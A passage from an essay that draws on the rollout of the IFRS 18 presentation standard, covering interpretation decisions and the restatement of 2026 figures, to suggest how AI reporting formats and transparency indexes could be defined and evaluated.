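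People will also disagree about what the definitions mean. KPMG reports that the committee that interprets IFRS standards issued its first tentative decisions on companies' own performance measures in June 2026, half a year before the standard becomes compulsory. AI developers would similarly ask whether a particular run counts as "training" or a particular prompt as "standard", and somebody would need the authority to answer.

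ESMA expects the new categories and subtotals to improve comparability, but there is little evidence yet because most companies have not started using them. Early adopters may also be the companies whose accounts need the least change.

The transition should provide better evidence. When companies report on 2027, they will have to restate their 2026 figures under the new rules, so analysts can compare two presentations of the same year. Any differences will come from the new presentation, not from changes in the business. Whenever researchers revise an AI reporting format or a transparency index, they could do the same by scoring the previous year's reports under the new rules as well.
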